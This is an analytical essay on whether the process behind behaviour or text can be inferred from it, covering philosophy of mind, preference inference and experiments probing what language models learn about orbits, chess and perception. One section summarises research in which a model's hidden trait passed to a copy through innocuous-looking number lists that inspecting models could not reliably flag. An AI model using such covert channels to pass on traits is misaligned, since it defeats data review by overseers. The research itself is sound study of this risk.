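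Sometimes the rival processes are equally large. Suppose a novelist keeps a log with one word a day, "novel" or "rest". Each book has a planning stage, which has a one in five chance of ending on any given day and so lasts five days on average, and then a drafting stage, which has a one in fifty chance and lasts fifty. Another novelist has the two chances swapped, so he plans for fifty days on average and drafts for five. Their logs have identical statistics, because the length of each run of "novel" is the sum of the two stages' random lengths, whichever stage comes first. Even with a thousand years of entries, you couldn't tell whether a log's author spent longer planning or drafting. Somebody who knew that novelists usually draft for longer than they plan would usually guess correctly, but could do so without reading the log.

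The novelist's log is a simple hidden Markov chain. Such a process moves at random between hidden states, with the next state depending only on the current one, and the observer sees only a symbol at each step. In *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, Blackwell and Koopmans (1957) studied chains with four hidden states and two visible symbols. They proved that, under certain conditions, the probabilities of just eight sequences, none longer than four symbols, determine the probability of every longer sequence. An observer who knows those eight probabilities can therefore predict as well as anyone who sees only the symbols. But a full description of the hidden chain requires twelve numbers, three for each state, so there are generally many different chains that the visible symbols cannot distinguish.

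Psychologists ran into the problem in a dispute about mental images. Some held that people picture things in a format like an array of dots. Others held that people store a description, a list of abstract statements about lines, lengths and angles. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between them. He described a theory of the mind as having three operations. E encodes what a person sees as an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and D turns the result into a response. Now take a different format, and let f be a rule that translates every representation in the old format into the new one and can be reversed. Define

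E* = f E,  T* = f T f⁻¹,  D* = D f⁻¹

where the operation on the right of each product happens first. A person who worked this way would encode into the new format, and could transform a representation by translating it back, applying the old operation and translating the result forward again. When the three operations run in sequence, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, which leaves D T E. The responses are therefore the same for everything the person could see.

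Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or a mirror image. They took longer when the letter was further from upright, which seems to suggest that they were turning a picture in their heads. A list of statements could also explain the delay if one statement gave the letter's angle and the mind changed that number in small steps until it matched an upright letter. Anderson thought that assuming small steps in a number was no more arbitrary than assuming small turns of a picture. His proof covers reaction times if each step takes the same time in both formats. For the same reason, a reader can identify a writer's process from pauses in typing only if they know how long the steps take.

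Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem was sound but did not support Anderson's conclusions. Among other assumptions, he attacked the idea that a reversible rule connects the states of the rival theories. This objection is serious because a description that omits some detail of a picture can't be translated back into the picture, and a person who relied on the description would make mistakes that a person with the picture would avoid. Anderson had excluded such cases by requiring the new format to preserve every distinction that the old one made. He therefore showed that behaviour can't distinguish between formats that hold the same information, but behaviour can still refute many others.

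Anderson did not think his result should discourage research, because many theories make wrong predictions, and any evidence that refutes a theory also refutes all its equivalents. He thought parsimony might eventually show whether the mind has one code for words and pictures or two. He believed it would take decisive physiological evidence to find out whether a code was pictorial, and in 1978 he saw none.

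### Whether there is always a fact to recover

The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further and imagined a linguist in a community whose language no outsider knows. A speaker says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since one of these is never present without the others. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as before would not settle the meaning, because the linguist must first translate the word for "same", and he can adjust that translation to fit any reading of "gavagai".

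Quine allowed only observable behaviour as evidence for meaning. According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he held that even all of this evidence together does not single out one scheme of what the words refer to. He concluded that there is no further fact about which scheme is right. This is a stronger claim than underdetermination in the case of the two coin-tossers, where one of them really did toss ahead, whether or not anybody could tell.

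A common reply to Quine, often associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, is that evidence underdetermines translation no more than it underdetermines physics. The essay *Determinacy of Translation* imagines that space is Newtonian most of the time and becomes Einsteinian whenever somebody runs a test. No observation logically excludes this, but that is no reason to think the nature of space is indeterminate. The essay adds that people have a first-person view of their own minds, while physicists have no such view of space. Raatikainen, in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, finds that no reply to Quine has won wide acceptance and that philosophers don't agree on exactly what he was claiming.

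The reply works well for the coin-tossers and the novelists, because the rival accounts describe different events. It is less clear that it works for mental images. Anderson sympathized with the view that the difference between two systems becomes almost meaningless once their operations match exactly. If that view is right, some questions about a writer's thinking that text leaves unanswered may have no answers.

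### Whether simplicity can choose

Physicists dismiss the idea of space that changes when tested because a simpler theory fits the same observations. A simplicity prior makes this a rule by favouring the shortest of the explanations that fit equally well. It would also discard the needlessly large machines that Moore's experimenter could not exclude. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that the rule fails when the aim is to find out what a person wants.

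They assume an observer who already knows a person's whole policy, π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. A writer's policy includes everything they would write in any circumstances. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function R, which scores each action by how much the person wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A planner and reward function fit the policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces it, so that p(R) = π.

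For any reward function, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe four pairs of planner and reward function that fit the behaviour. They call three of them degenerate, and the fourth reverses whichever pair a sensible observer would choose.

| Planner | Reward | Resulting account of a man who swims every afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same things whatever the reward | Zero for everything | He wants nothing, and swims anyway |
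| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to avoid exactly what he does, and always fails |
| The reverse of a sensible planner | The reverse of a sensible reward | He hates cool water and exercise, and is as good at getting what he hates as other people are at getting what they like |

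Asking the man does not help, because his answer is also part of the policy. If he says that he loves swimming, then on the last account, saying so is another bad choice.

A simplicity prior might seem bound to reject such oddities. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. Anybody who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a few extra instructions. So for some small constant c, every pair that fits satisfies

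K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

No pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. But each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few instructions, such as "ignore the reward" or "reward whatever the policy does", so its complexity is at most K(π) + c, which puts it among the simplest pairs that fit. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, because the planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy.

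A sensible pair is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this and don't prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what these people want has to specify the size of the distortion in each case, and do the same for every other bias. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as a bias, so the policy alone may not determine these details.

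Critics of the conjecture reply that something in the swimmer's head produces his behaviour. If that something consists of sensible wants and imperfect planning, the sensible pair could be the shortest way to generate the policy, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it. Critics also say that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, since a physicist could replace the laws of nature with the single law "what happens is whatever is on this list" and attach a list of all events. Few people draw that conclusion about physics. The swimmer's case differs in that the choice between pairs matters to someone who wants to know which of his actions were mistakes, even though any pair that fits his behaviour is enough to predict it.

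These objections don't rule out the reversed pair, because it needs only two more minus signs than the sensible pair, however short that is. Suppose the minus signs add ten bits. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would then favour the sensible pair by about a thousand to one. But that ratio depends on the programming language, because program lengths do. In a language whose built-in planner picked the worst option, the reversed pair could be shorter, and nothing the swimmer ever does could show which language is the right one.

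### Assumptions that readers bring

People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they could not have learned from observation alone. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* adds that the description of people that best identifies what they want need not be the simplest. Philosophers responding to Quine had already proposed similar assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces the problem from Quine to Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett. Davidson's best-known proposal, the principle of charity, tells an interpreter to assume that speakers are mostly rational and mostly right.

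Agreement between readers doesn't prove that their assumptions are correct, since they could all be making the same mistake. But readers have some reason to trust their assumptions about other people, because readers and writers have similar brains and lives, and each reader knows their own case from the inside. This reason is weaker for people very unlike the reader. A language model can also learn the assumptions, because people constantly write things like "he only bought the car to impress his neighbours". A model that predicts such sentences well will tend to reproduce the writers' judgements, but the text can't show that those judgements are true.

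Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it would not necessarily have eliminated animals that wanted the wrong things. An ancestor that wanted to starve but always chose the worst way to do it would have eaten well and left as many descendants as one that enjoyed food. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a subtler use of evolution, which treats human biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power in the environment where people evolved. This would restrict the possible planners, but they think it extremely difficult to carry out. It also assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they say is certainly false.

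Knowledge of the brain rules out more of the processes that could have produced a text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is far too many for anyone to talk by looking up replies in a table. A brain recording could also show whether a novelist had a murderer in mind from the start. Motives are harder to identify. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting very confidently. She holds a full house, three kings and two tens, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Alice calls, and two opposite motives could explain it. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he has the tens.

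Looking inside Alice's head could settle the matter if it showed whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would need to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nothing in the brain is labelled. In practice, an observer would watch Alice play other hands, such as one where she already knew what Bob was holding. If she folded a winning hand then, most people would conclude that she wanted him to win.

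That conclusion depends on assuming that people get what they want more often than what they dread, at least when the choice is easy. Most readers assume this without noticing, and it is enough to rule out the reversed pair. But it does not rule out the account on which people want to do exactly what they do. To reject that account, a reader must also assume that people make mistakes, and then decide which actions were mistakes.

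## Does a system that predicts text well recover the process behind it?

A perfect predictor need not work the same way as the process that produced its data. Only experiments can show whether real networks end up using the same process. Researchers can check the result only if they already know the process, as they do for planets and board games, or can measure it another way, as psychologists do when they time people reading.

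### Orbits without Newton

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry predicted where the planets would be but did not explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

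Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler could, also learns the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They simulated ten million solar systems as sequences of positions and trained a transformer to predict the next position. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can draw directly on every earlier item in a sequence. In solar systems it had never seen, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

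This accuracy did not show how the network made its predictions, so Vafa and colleagues tested its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations of its data to others. A few examples fit many possible patterns, so a learner's predictions beyond them reflect this tendency. In Newton's theory, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up a state that determines what happens next. The researchers invented 100 simple rules that turn a state into a number. For each rule, they trained a fresh copy of the network a little further on 100 examples and recorded its predictions for other orbits.

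Many extrapolations from 100 examples are reasonable, so the researchers tested the answers for consistency rather than correctness. They checked whether copies of the network consistently gave similar answers for orbits in similar states, as a learner that relied on the state would. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

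Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, then ran a program that searches for a formula that fits its predictions. For one sample of solar systems the program returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense, and for four other samples it returned different formulas that made no sense either. A simple method that started from the true state recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that the network relies on piecemeal rules that vary with the task. The five formulas are good evidence that the network was not using Newton's law. They are weak evidence that it used five separate rules, because a formula search returns something even when the predictions are erratic.

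Knowing the law in words may not be enough either. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a planet's whole path and ten of its 450 force values, without saying the values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the rest were poor, although their training text contained plenty of physics. The test was small, and much stronger models have appeared since.

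The orbits could be predicted equally well by fitting ellipses or by calculating Newtonian forces. Vafa and colleagues had left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. The orbits also contain almost no information about a planet's mass, because a light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun. To allow for this, the researchers gave the network two true force values from each solar system in the force test, so that it only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. The network still did not recover Newton's law.

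### What it took to get Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. A network starts with random numbers for each word, so it has to learn from examples that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. This network had learned the positions of the bins poorly. When Liu and colleagues plotted its internal codes for the points of a circular orbit, they found four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. A network that represents positions so imprecisely can hardly calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

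A new network took the coordinates as ordinary numbers. It generated an orbit by using each prediction as its next input, so small errors grew until planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training made its predictions much less sensitive to slightly wrong inputs. The network then predicted orbits more accurately than the best version that sorted coordinates into bins.

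The network's activations also encoded the ellipse. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's activations. The probes recovered the ellipse's size, shape and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses.

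It became something like Newton only when the researchers let it see no more than the two latest positions. The equation of motion suggests why. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, or the force per unit of mass. The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the sun. A network that sees many positions can average them to fit an ellipse. With only two, it is easier to add the acceleration, which in this simulation depended only on where the planet was. The probes now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, and the ellipse with about 0.9.

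The short window suited this simulation unusually well because every sun in it pulled with the same strength. Vafa and colleagues had varied the sun's mass tenfold. Two positions show how a planet is moving but not how strongly its sun is pulling, so a network limited to two positions could not have predicted their systems accurately.

Networks trained on similar orbits thus learned to fit ellipses, calculate forces, or apply a jumble of rules, depending on how they received the positions and how many past positions they could use. The ellipse-fitting network predicted best because averaging over many positions made it less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by accuracy would therefore have picked it, even though Liu and colleagues had generated the orbits by calculating forces step by step. More orbits of the same kind would not have corrected that choice, but a disturbance such as a passing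 star might have, because the law of force would still apply after the planet left its old ellipse.

Designers who wanted a network to work the way writers do would face the same problem. Liu and colleagues tried a window of two because they already knew Newton's theory, but nobody has an equally good theory of how people write.

### Chess players and their moves

Chess transcripts resemble ordinary writing more than orbits do, because people of different abilities produce them. A transcript lists the moves but never shows the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small transformer to predict the next character in 16 million online games, without giving it the rules. Linear probes on the trained network identified what was on each square 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained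 network of the same design. Another probe distinguished weak players from strong ones 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on the untrained network.

The board is hidden only in a weak sense, since anyone who knows the rules can work it out from the moves. Skill is hidden in a stronger sense, because it is a trait of the player that the moves don't record. The network learned to detect it because strong and weak players choose different moves, as one would expect if prediction requires modelling causes. But knowing a player's rating tells us little about how they arrived at any particular move.

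A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Karvonen also edited the activations. One edit subtracted the pattern for a pawn on a certain square without changing the transcript. If the network relied on that pattern, its moves should then have been legal on a board without that pawn. Across 5,000 such edits, the moves were legal on the modified board 92% of the time, compared with about 41% without the edits.

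The network's estimate of skill also affected its play. When games began with 20 random moves, the network scored 17% against a weak setting of a standard chess program. Adding the pattern for strong players raised its score to 43%. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players, so the network probably played badly because it was predicting weak players' moves.

Later work found that these networks learn the rules incompletely. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and tested each against an opponent that always moved legally but chose the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The networks with the most training data chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary games, but this opponent led all of them to make illegal moves. One network trained on 16 million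 human games made an illegal move in about 38% of games that began with familiar openings and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the board their probes recovered had much influence on the moves. In one experiment, the opponent tried to confuse the probe instead. When the network trained on human games then made an illegal move, that move was also illegal on the board the probe recovered about four times in five. This conflicts with Karvonen's result less than it seems to, because Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer of each network, and by then the network may have already turned the board into a choice of move. Karvonen recovered the board most accurately about three-quarters of the way through, and in the smaller of two networks, edits to the last layer worked half as often as edits to the best layer.

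Vafa and colleagues took a network that could already predict moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a grid, and trained it to write out the board as well. Many of its boards were wrong, but they often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones three turns later, so a perfect predictor must eventually distinguish them. But a transformer has access to the whole transcript at every turn, so it doesn't need to track the difference until it changes which moves are legal. A model that predicts a diary might likewise represent the writer's illness only as far as it affects the next few words.

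### Predicting better than people do

People also predict text as they read, and psychologists can measure some of the effects. A word's surprisal is a measure of how unexpected it is, given the words before it. Training a language model lowers this same measure across its training text. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of ten bits. According to surprisal theory, readers need more time for words with higher surprisal. Researchers test this by tracking readers' eye movements or by having them press a key to see each new word.

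Researchers can estimate how likely a word is to come next by asking people to complete sentences. But few people would complete "I purchased a" with either "banana" or "cassowary", so reliably comparing two unlikely words could take many millions of participants. A language model provides the probabilities immediately.

Until about 2022, language models that predicted text better also matched human reading times more closely. Since then the relationship has reversed, according to Oh and Linzen (2026) in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. This suggests that a system can predict text well without predicting it as people do. Oh and Linzen argue that the models have become much better than people at predicting words. A model is likely to predict "Tupelo" as the city where Elvis Presley was born, but many readers never knew that or have forgotten it. A typical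 English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion.

Models also have near-perfect access to the earlier words of a text. People struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" because they lose track of which animal did the eating. Probabilities from language models don't predict how much readers slow down at "ate".

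Oh and Linzen acknowledge that the evidence for their explanation is preliminary, but some experiments support it. Models trained on less text match reading times better, and in most studies models with weaker access to earlier words do too. Limiting a model's memory can therefore make its predictions more like a human reader's, much as a short window made the planetary network more Newtonian.

The worsening match with reading times shows that a system can become better at predicting human text while its predictions become less like a human reader's. It is not evidence that models fail to capture what writers know, because reading times come from readers, who often know less than the writer. Whoever wrote that Elvis was born in Tupelo knew it, so a model that predicts "Tupelo" matches the writer's knowledge better than a reader who is surprised by the word.

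### When the outputs match

Even a close match with human behaviour would not show what process produced that behaviour. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three small language models with people's completions of 3,085 sentences. Two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, matched the human completions moderately well, and their final probabilities correlated with each other at 0.92.

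The researchers then applied each model's final step to its earlier layers, to see which words it would have favoured if it had stopped there. Given part of a sentence about Easter Island's ecosystem, an early layer of Pythia produced mostly strings of punctuation, while GPT-2's first layer produced words such as "the" and "a". Over many sentences, the probability of the words people had chosen rose gradually through Pythia's layers, but in GPT-2 it jumped at the end. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat the two models' surprisal values as interchangeable, because the models compute them differently.

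Some of this difference may be only in format. GPT-2 uses the same table to turn words into numbers at the start and numbers back into words at the end. Pythia uses two separate tables, so its final step may be unsuited to reading its early layers. Two systems can carry out matching operations in different codes, as Anderson argued about mental images. Stronger evidence would come from changing something inside each model and comparing the effects, as Karvonen did with the missing pawn.

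Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend varying the design or training of many models to find out which changes destroy their resemblance to people. Researchers learn more this way than from a single model that behaves like a person, which shows only one possible mechanism for that behavior.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to critics and defend the use of language models to study the human mind. One of the critics, Philip Resnik, imagined aliens who learn to write by reading everything people have ever written. He asked why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their heads to correspond to ours. He pointed out that sharks and dolphins both catch fish, but sharks find them by sensing electric fields and dolphins find them by using echoes.

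The disagreement is partly about how many good solutions there are. A hard problem may have so few that different systems arrive at similar ones, and Futrell and Mahowald see signs of this in vision, where artificial networks resemble the visual system. Resnik doubts that the same is true of language, which he thinks is hard because it combines several very different problems. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process sounds, grammar and meaning together more than this division suggests.

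Futrell and Mahowald also argue that language models would be useful even if their mechanisms turned out to be very different from those of people, just as dolphin scientists would learn a lot about what catching prey requires if they could examine the brains of sharks. This is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't allow anyone to infer how a person wrote a text from how a model predicts it. They accept that researchers have to establish any convergence between models and people by experiment.

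### A trace that only a similar reader picks up

Some traces of the process behind a text may be recoverable mainly by readers who resemble the writer. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights.

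Some algebra shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that both models start with weights θ, and that acquiring the trait changes the first model's weights by a small amount δ. Its output on any input then changes by about Jδ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. If the second model takes a small training step to imitate that output, its own weights change by about ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

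δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so a small step of imitation usually moves the second model closer to the first model's change and can't move it away, whatever the text is about. This guarantee doesn't apply to a model with different starting weights, because its J is different.

The preference for owls must have changed which numbers the first model was likely to write, so the lists carried a trace of it. A reader who knew exactly how probable each list was with and without the trait could detect it from the likelihood ratio. Most readers don't know those probabilities, and Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the trait by having other models inspect the data, although the copy acquired it from the same data without needing to identify it.

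These models needed similar weights, much as Collingwood thought a reader needs experience sufficiently like the writer's. No two people share a starting point as exactly as two copies of a model do, so the experiment is not evidence that human writers transmit traits this way. But it shows that a text may carry a trace of the system that wrote it even when capable readers find none.

### Thinking like a person in order to predict one

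A language model that predicts human writing might reproduce some of the writer's steps or arrive at the same words in a different way. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, raised this issue in an April 2023 comment on Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He agreed that a good enough predictor would eventually think in very unhuman ways, but he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it.

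Christiano suggested comparing two ways for a model to predict how a news story will turn out. In one, it predicts the outcome directly. In the other, it predicts what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the model does better with the steps, some of its ability comes from copying those steps, and they help it for the same reason they help people. He expected each method to do better in some respects, because models also have much tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

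Writing out reasoning steps gives a model more computation before it answers, which could improve its answer even if the steps did not resemble a person's. A fairer test would compare the results with those the model gets from the same amount of extra computation without human-like reasoning.

Another comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that limits on computation determine which method a model uses. A predictor with unlimited resources could use any method, but a real one has to use its computation where it improves predictions most. Suppose a child always forgets to carry when adding. The way to predict the child's answers with the least computation is probably to add without carrying. If the child's mistakes are random instead, predicting each one would be like predicting lottery numbers, and a limited system would do better to use its computation elsewhere.

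The same need for efficiency can also lead a model away from human methods, because models and people have different limits. A reader who has lost track of an earlier word must go back or guess, while a transformer can access every earlier word directly and doesn't need to reproduce the reader's difficulty.

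## Can what people see, smell and touch be recovered from their words?

In 1858 William Gladstone, later Britain's prime minister, tried to work out from Homer's vocabulary how the early Greeks saw colour. Homer described blood, a dark cloud, a disturbed sea and the rainbow as *porphyreos*, which meant purple or dark red in later Greek. He called both the sea and oxen "wine-looking", and he never called the sky blue. Christopher Howse, in The Spectator, counts about 170 uses of black in Homer and 100 of white, but only 13 of red. Gladstone concluded that Homer's colour words mostly described how light or dark things were, and that "the organ of colour and its impressions were but partially developed" among the Greeks of that age.

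Many readers took Gladstone to mean that the Greeks were colour-blind. The writer Grant Allen objected in 1879, correctly, that three thousand years is too short for a new sense to evolve. But *Gladstone as linguist* (Sampson, 2013) shows that Gladstone had explicitly denied any defect in Greek eyes. Gladstone thought that people have to learn to pick out colours, and that the Greeks of Homer's time had only begun to. Sampson compares this to looking at a landscape with a geologist, who sees drumlins (hills shaped by a glacier) where other people, with eyes just as good, see only hills.

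Sampson thinks Gladstone's idea that Homer saw hues less clearly than we do deserved a better hearing, but Homer's words are poor evidence for it. He would be about as likely to use them if he saw hues as clearly as anyone and his language had more words for lightness and shine. English speakers call a huntsman's scarlet coat pink and a yellow wine white, and nobody takes this as evidence of poor colour vision. Many languages have a single word for green and blue, but their speakers can still see that grass and sky differ in colour. Gladstone himself noticed that surviving ancient paintwork was much more reliable evidence than ancient writing about colour. He had good reason to work out what *porphyreos* meant from the things Homer described with it, but he was wrong to assume that Homer's mind lacked any distinction his vocabulary didn't make.

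Gladstone wanted to know how a whole people's perceptions related to one another, for instance whether blood and the sea looked alike to them. A reader might instead want to know what one writer saw on one occasion, or what seeing it felt like. Most experiments with language models have tested these relations between perceptions, because they are the easiest to check. People can rate how alike two colours look, and researchers can check whether a model trained on text gives similar ratings.

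### A map of colours drawn from words

Text can show which colours look alike even if nobody describes how they look. Suppose an archive mentions four colours only in connection with four things, this many times each:

| | Flame | Lime | Sea | Plum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Yellow | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each row can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its four counts. The distance between red and yellow is then √(0² + 10² + 0² + 10²), or about 14. Yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red are also about 14 apart. Red and green are 20 apart, as are yellow and blue. Four points with those distances lie at the corners of a square in the order red, yellow, green, blue, which is also their order around the colour wheel. Somebody who had never seen a colour could have worked out this order by counting.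 The method works because some things, such as the sea, vary in colour or fall between two colour names, so writers who can see them use both names.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested whether language models had learned this kind of structure. They imagine explorers who reach a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text, and ask how much of the species' perceptual world the explorers could reconstruct. In place of the explorers they used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models now several generations old. They gave the models written descriptions of two colours, notes, levels of loudness, consonants, tastes or instruments, along with three examples of human ratings, and asked how similar the two were. They averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the result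 with people's similarity ratings for the same pair, or with how often people had confused the two.

| Type of perception | Best model's correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the ratings from two halves of the human listeners correlated at only 0.46. GPT-4's colour ratings also reproduced the colour wheel.

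The high figure for colour is partly due to the researchers' use of hex codes to describe the samples. These codes give the amounts of red, green and blue light, so a model could compare two of them by arithmetic without having learned how colours look. The results for pitch are harder to dismiss. People hear notes an octave (twelve semitones) apart as especially alike, even though notes eleven semitones apart are closer in frequency. The models' similarity ratings also jumped at twelve semitones. The models may have learned this from books on music theory rather than from listeners' descriptions, but those books also record what people hear.

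The language of the prompt also made a difference. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 in Russian to name 330 colour samples, it drew the same distinction but put the boundary in a different place. It usually called 18 samples *siniy* and 33 *goluboy*, while Russian speakers usually called 29 *siniy* and 26 *goluboy*.

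### Senses and movements

Similarity ratings for colours and notes cover a small part of what people perceive. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models and people on about 4,442 words, such as "flower" and "justice", using two existing collections of human ratings. In the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on qualities that don't directly concern the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is and how easy it is to picture. In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and through movements of five parts of the body, such as the hands and the torso.

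Xu and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all from 2023. The OpenAI models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. They then compared a model's agreement with an individual person to the agreement between two people. The table gives the number of qualities on which they found no sign that the model's agreement was lower.

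| Model | Non-sensory qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did worse on the senses than on the other qualities. But GPT-4 matched people on four of the six senses, and fell furthest short on hearing, so the paper's title describes the other three models better. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), which covers models up to GPT-4o, is less favourable. Larger models came closer to human ratings of the senses, but every model's ratings differed more from people's ratings than people's ratings did from one another.

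Xu and colleagues also tested whether the same words are similar for models as for people when several qualities are combined. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is much more like noodles than like roses once taste and appearance are included. On this test, the OpenAI models were only slightly worse on the senses than on the non-sensory qualities, but far worse on movement. The Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement.

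The researchers offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about how they move, leaving only a weak trace in the text, from which a better reader or a larger archive could recover more. Or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body, in which case more text will not help. These results don't show which explanation is right.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5, and Gemini over PaLM 2, in rating the qualities that people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's. Ratings of touch also improved, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough.

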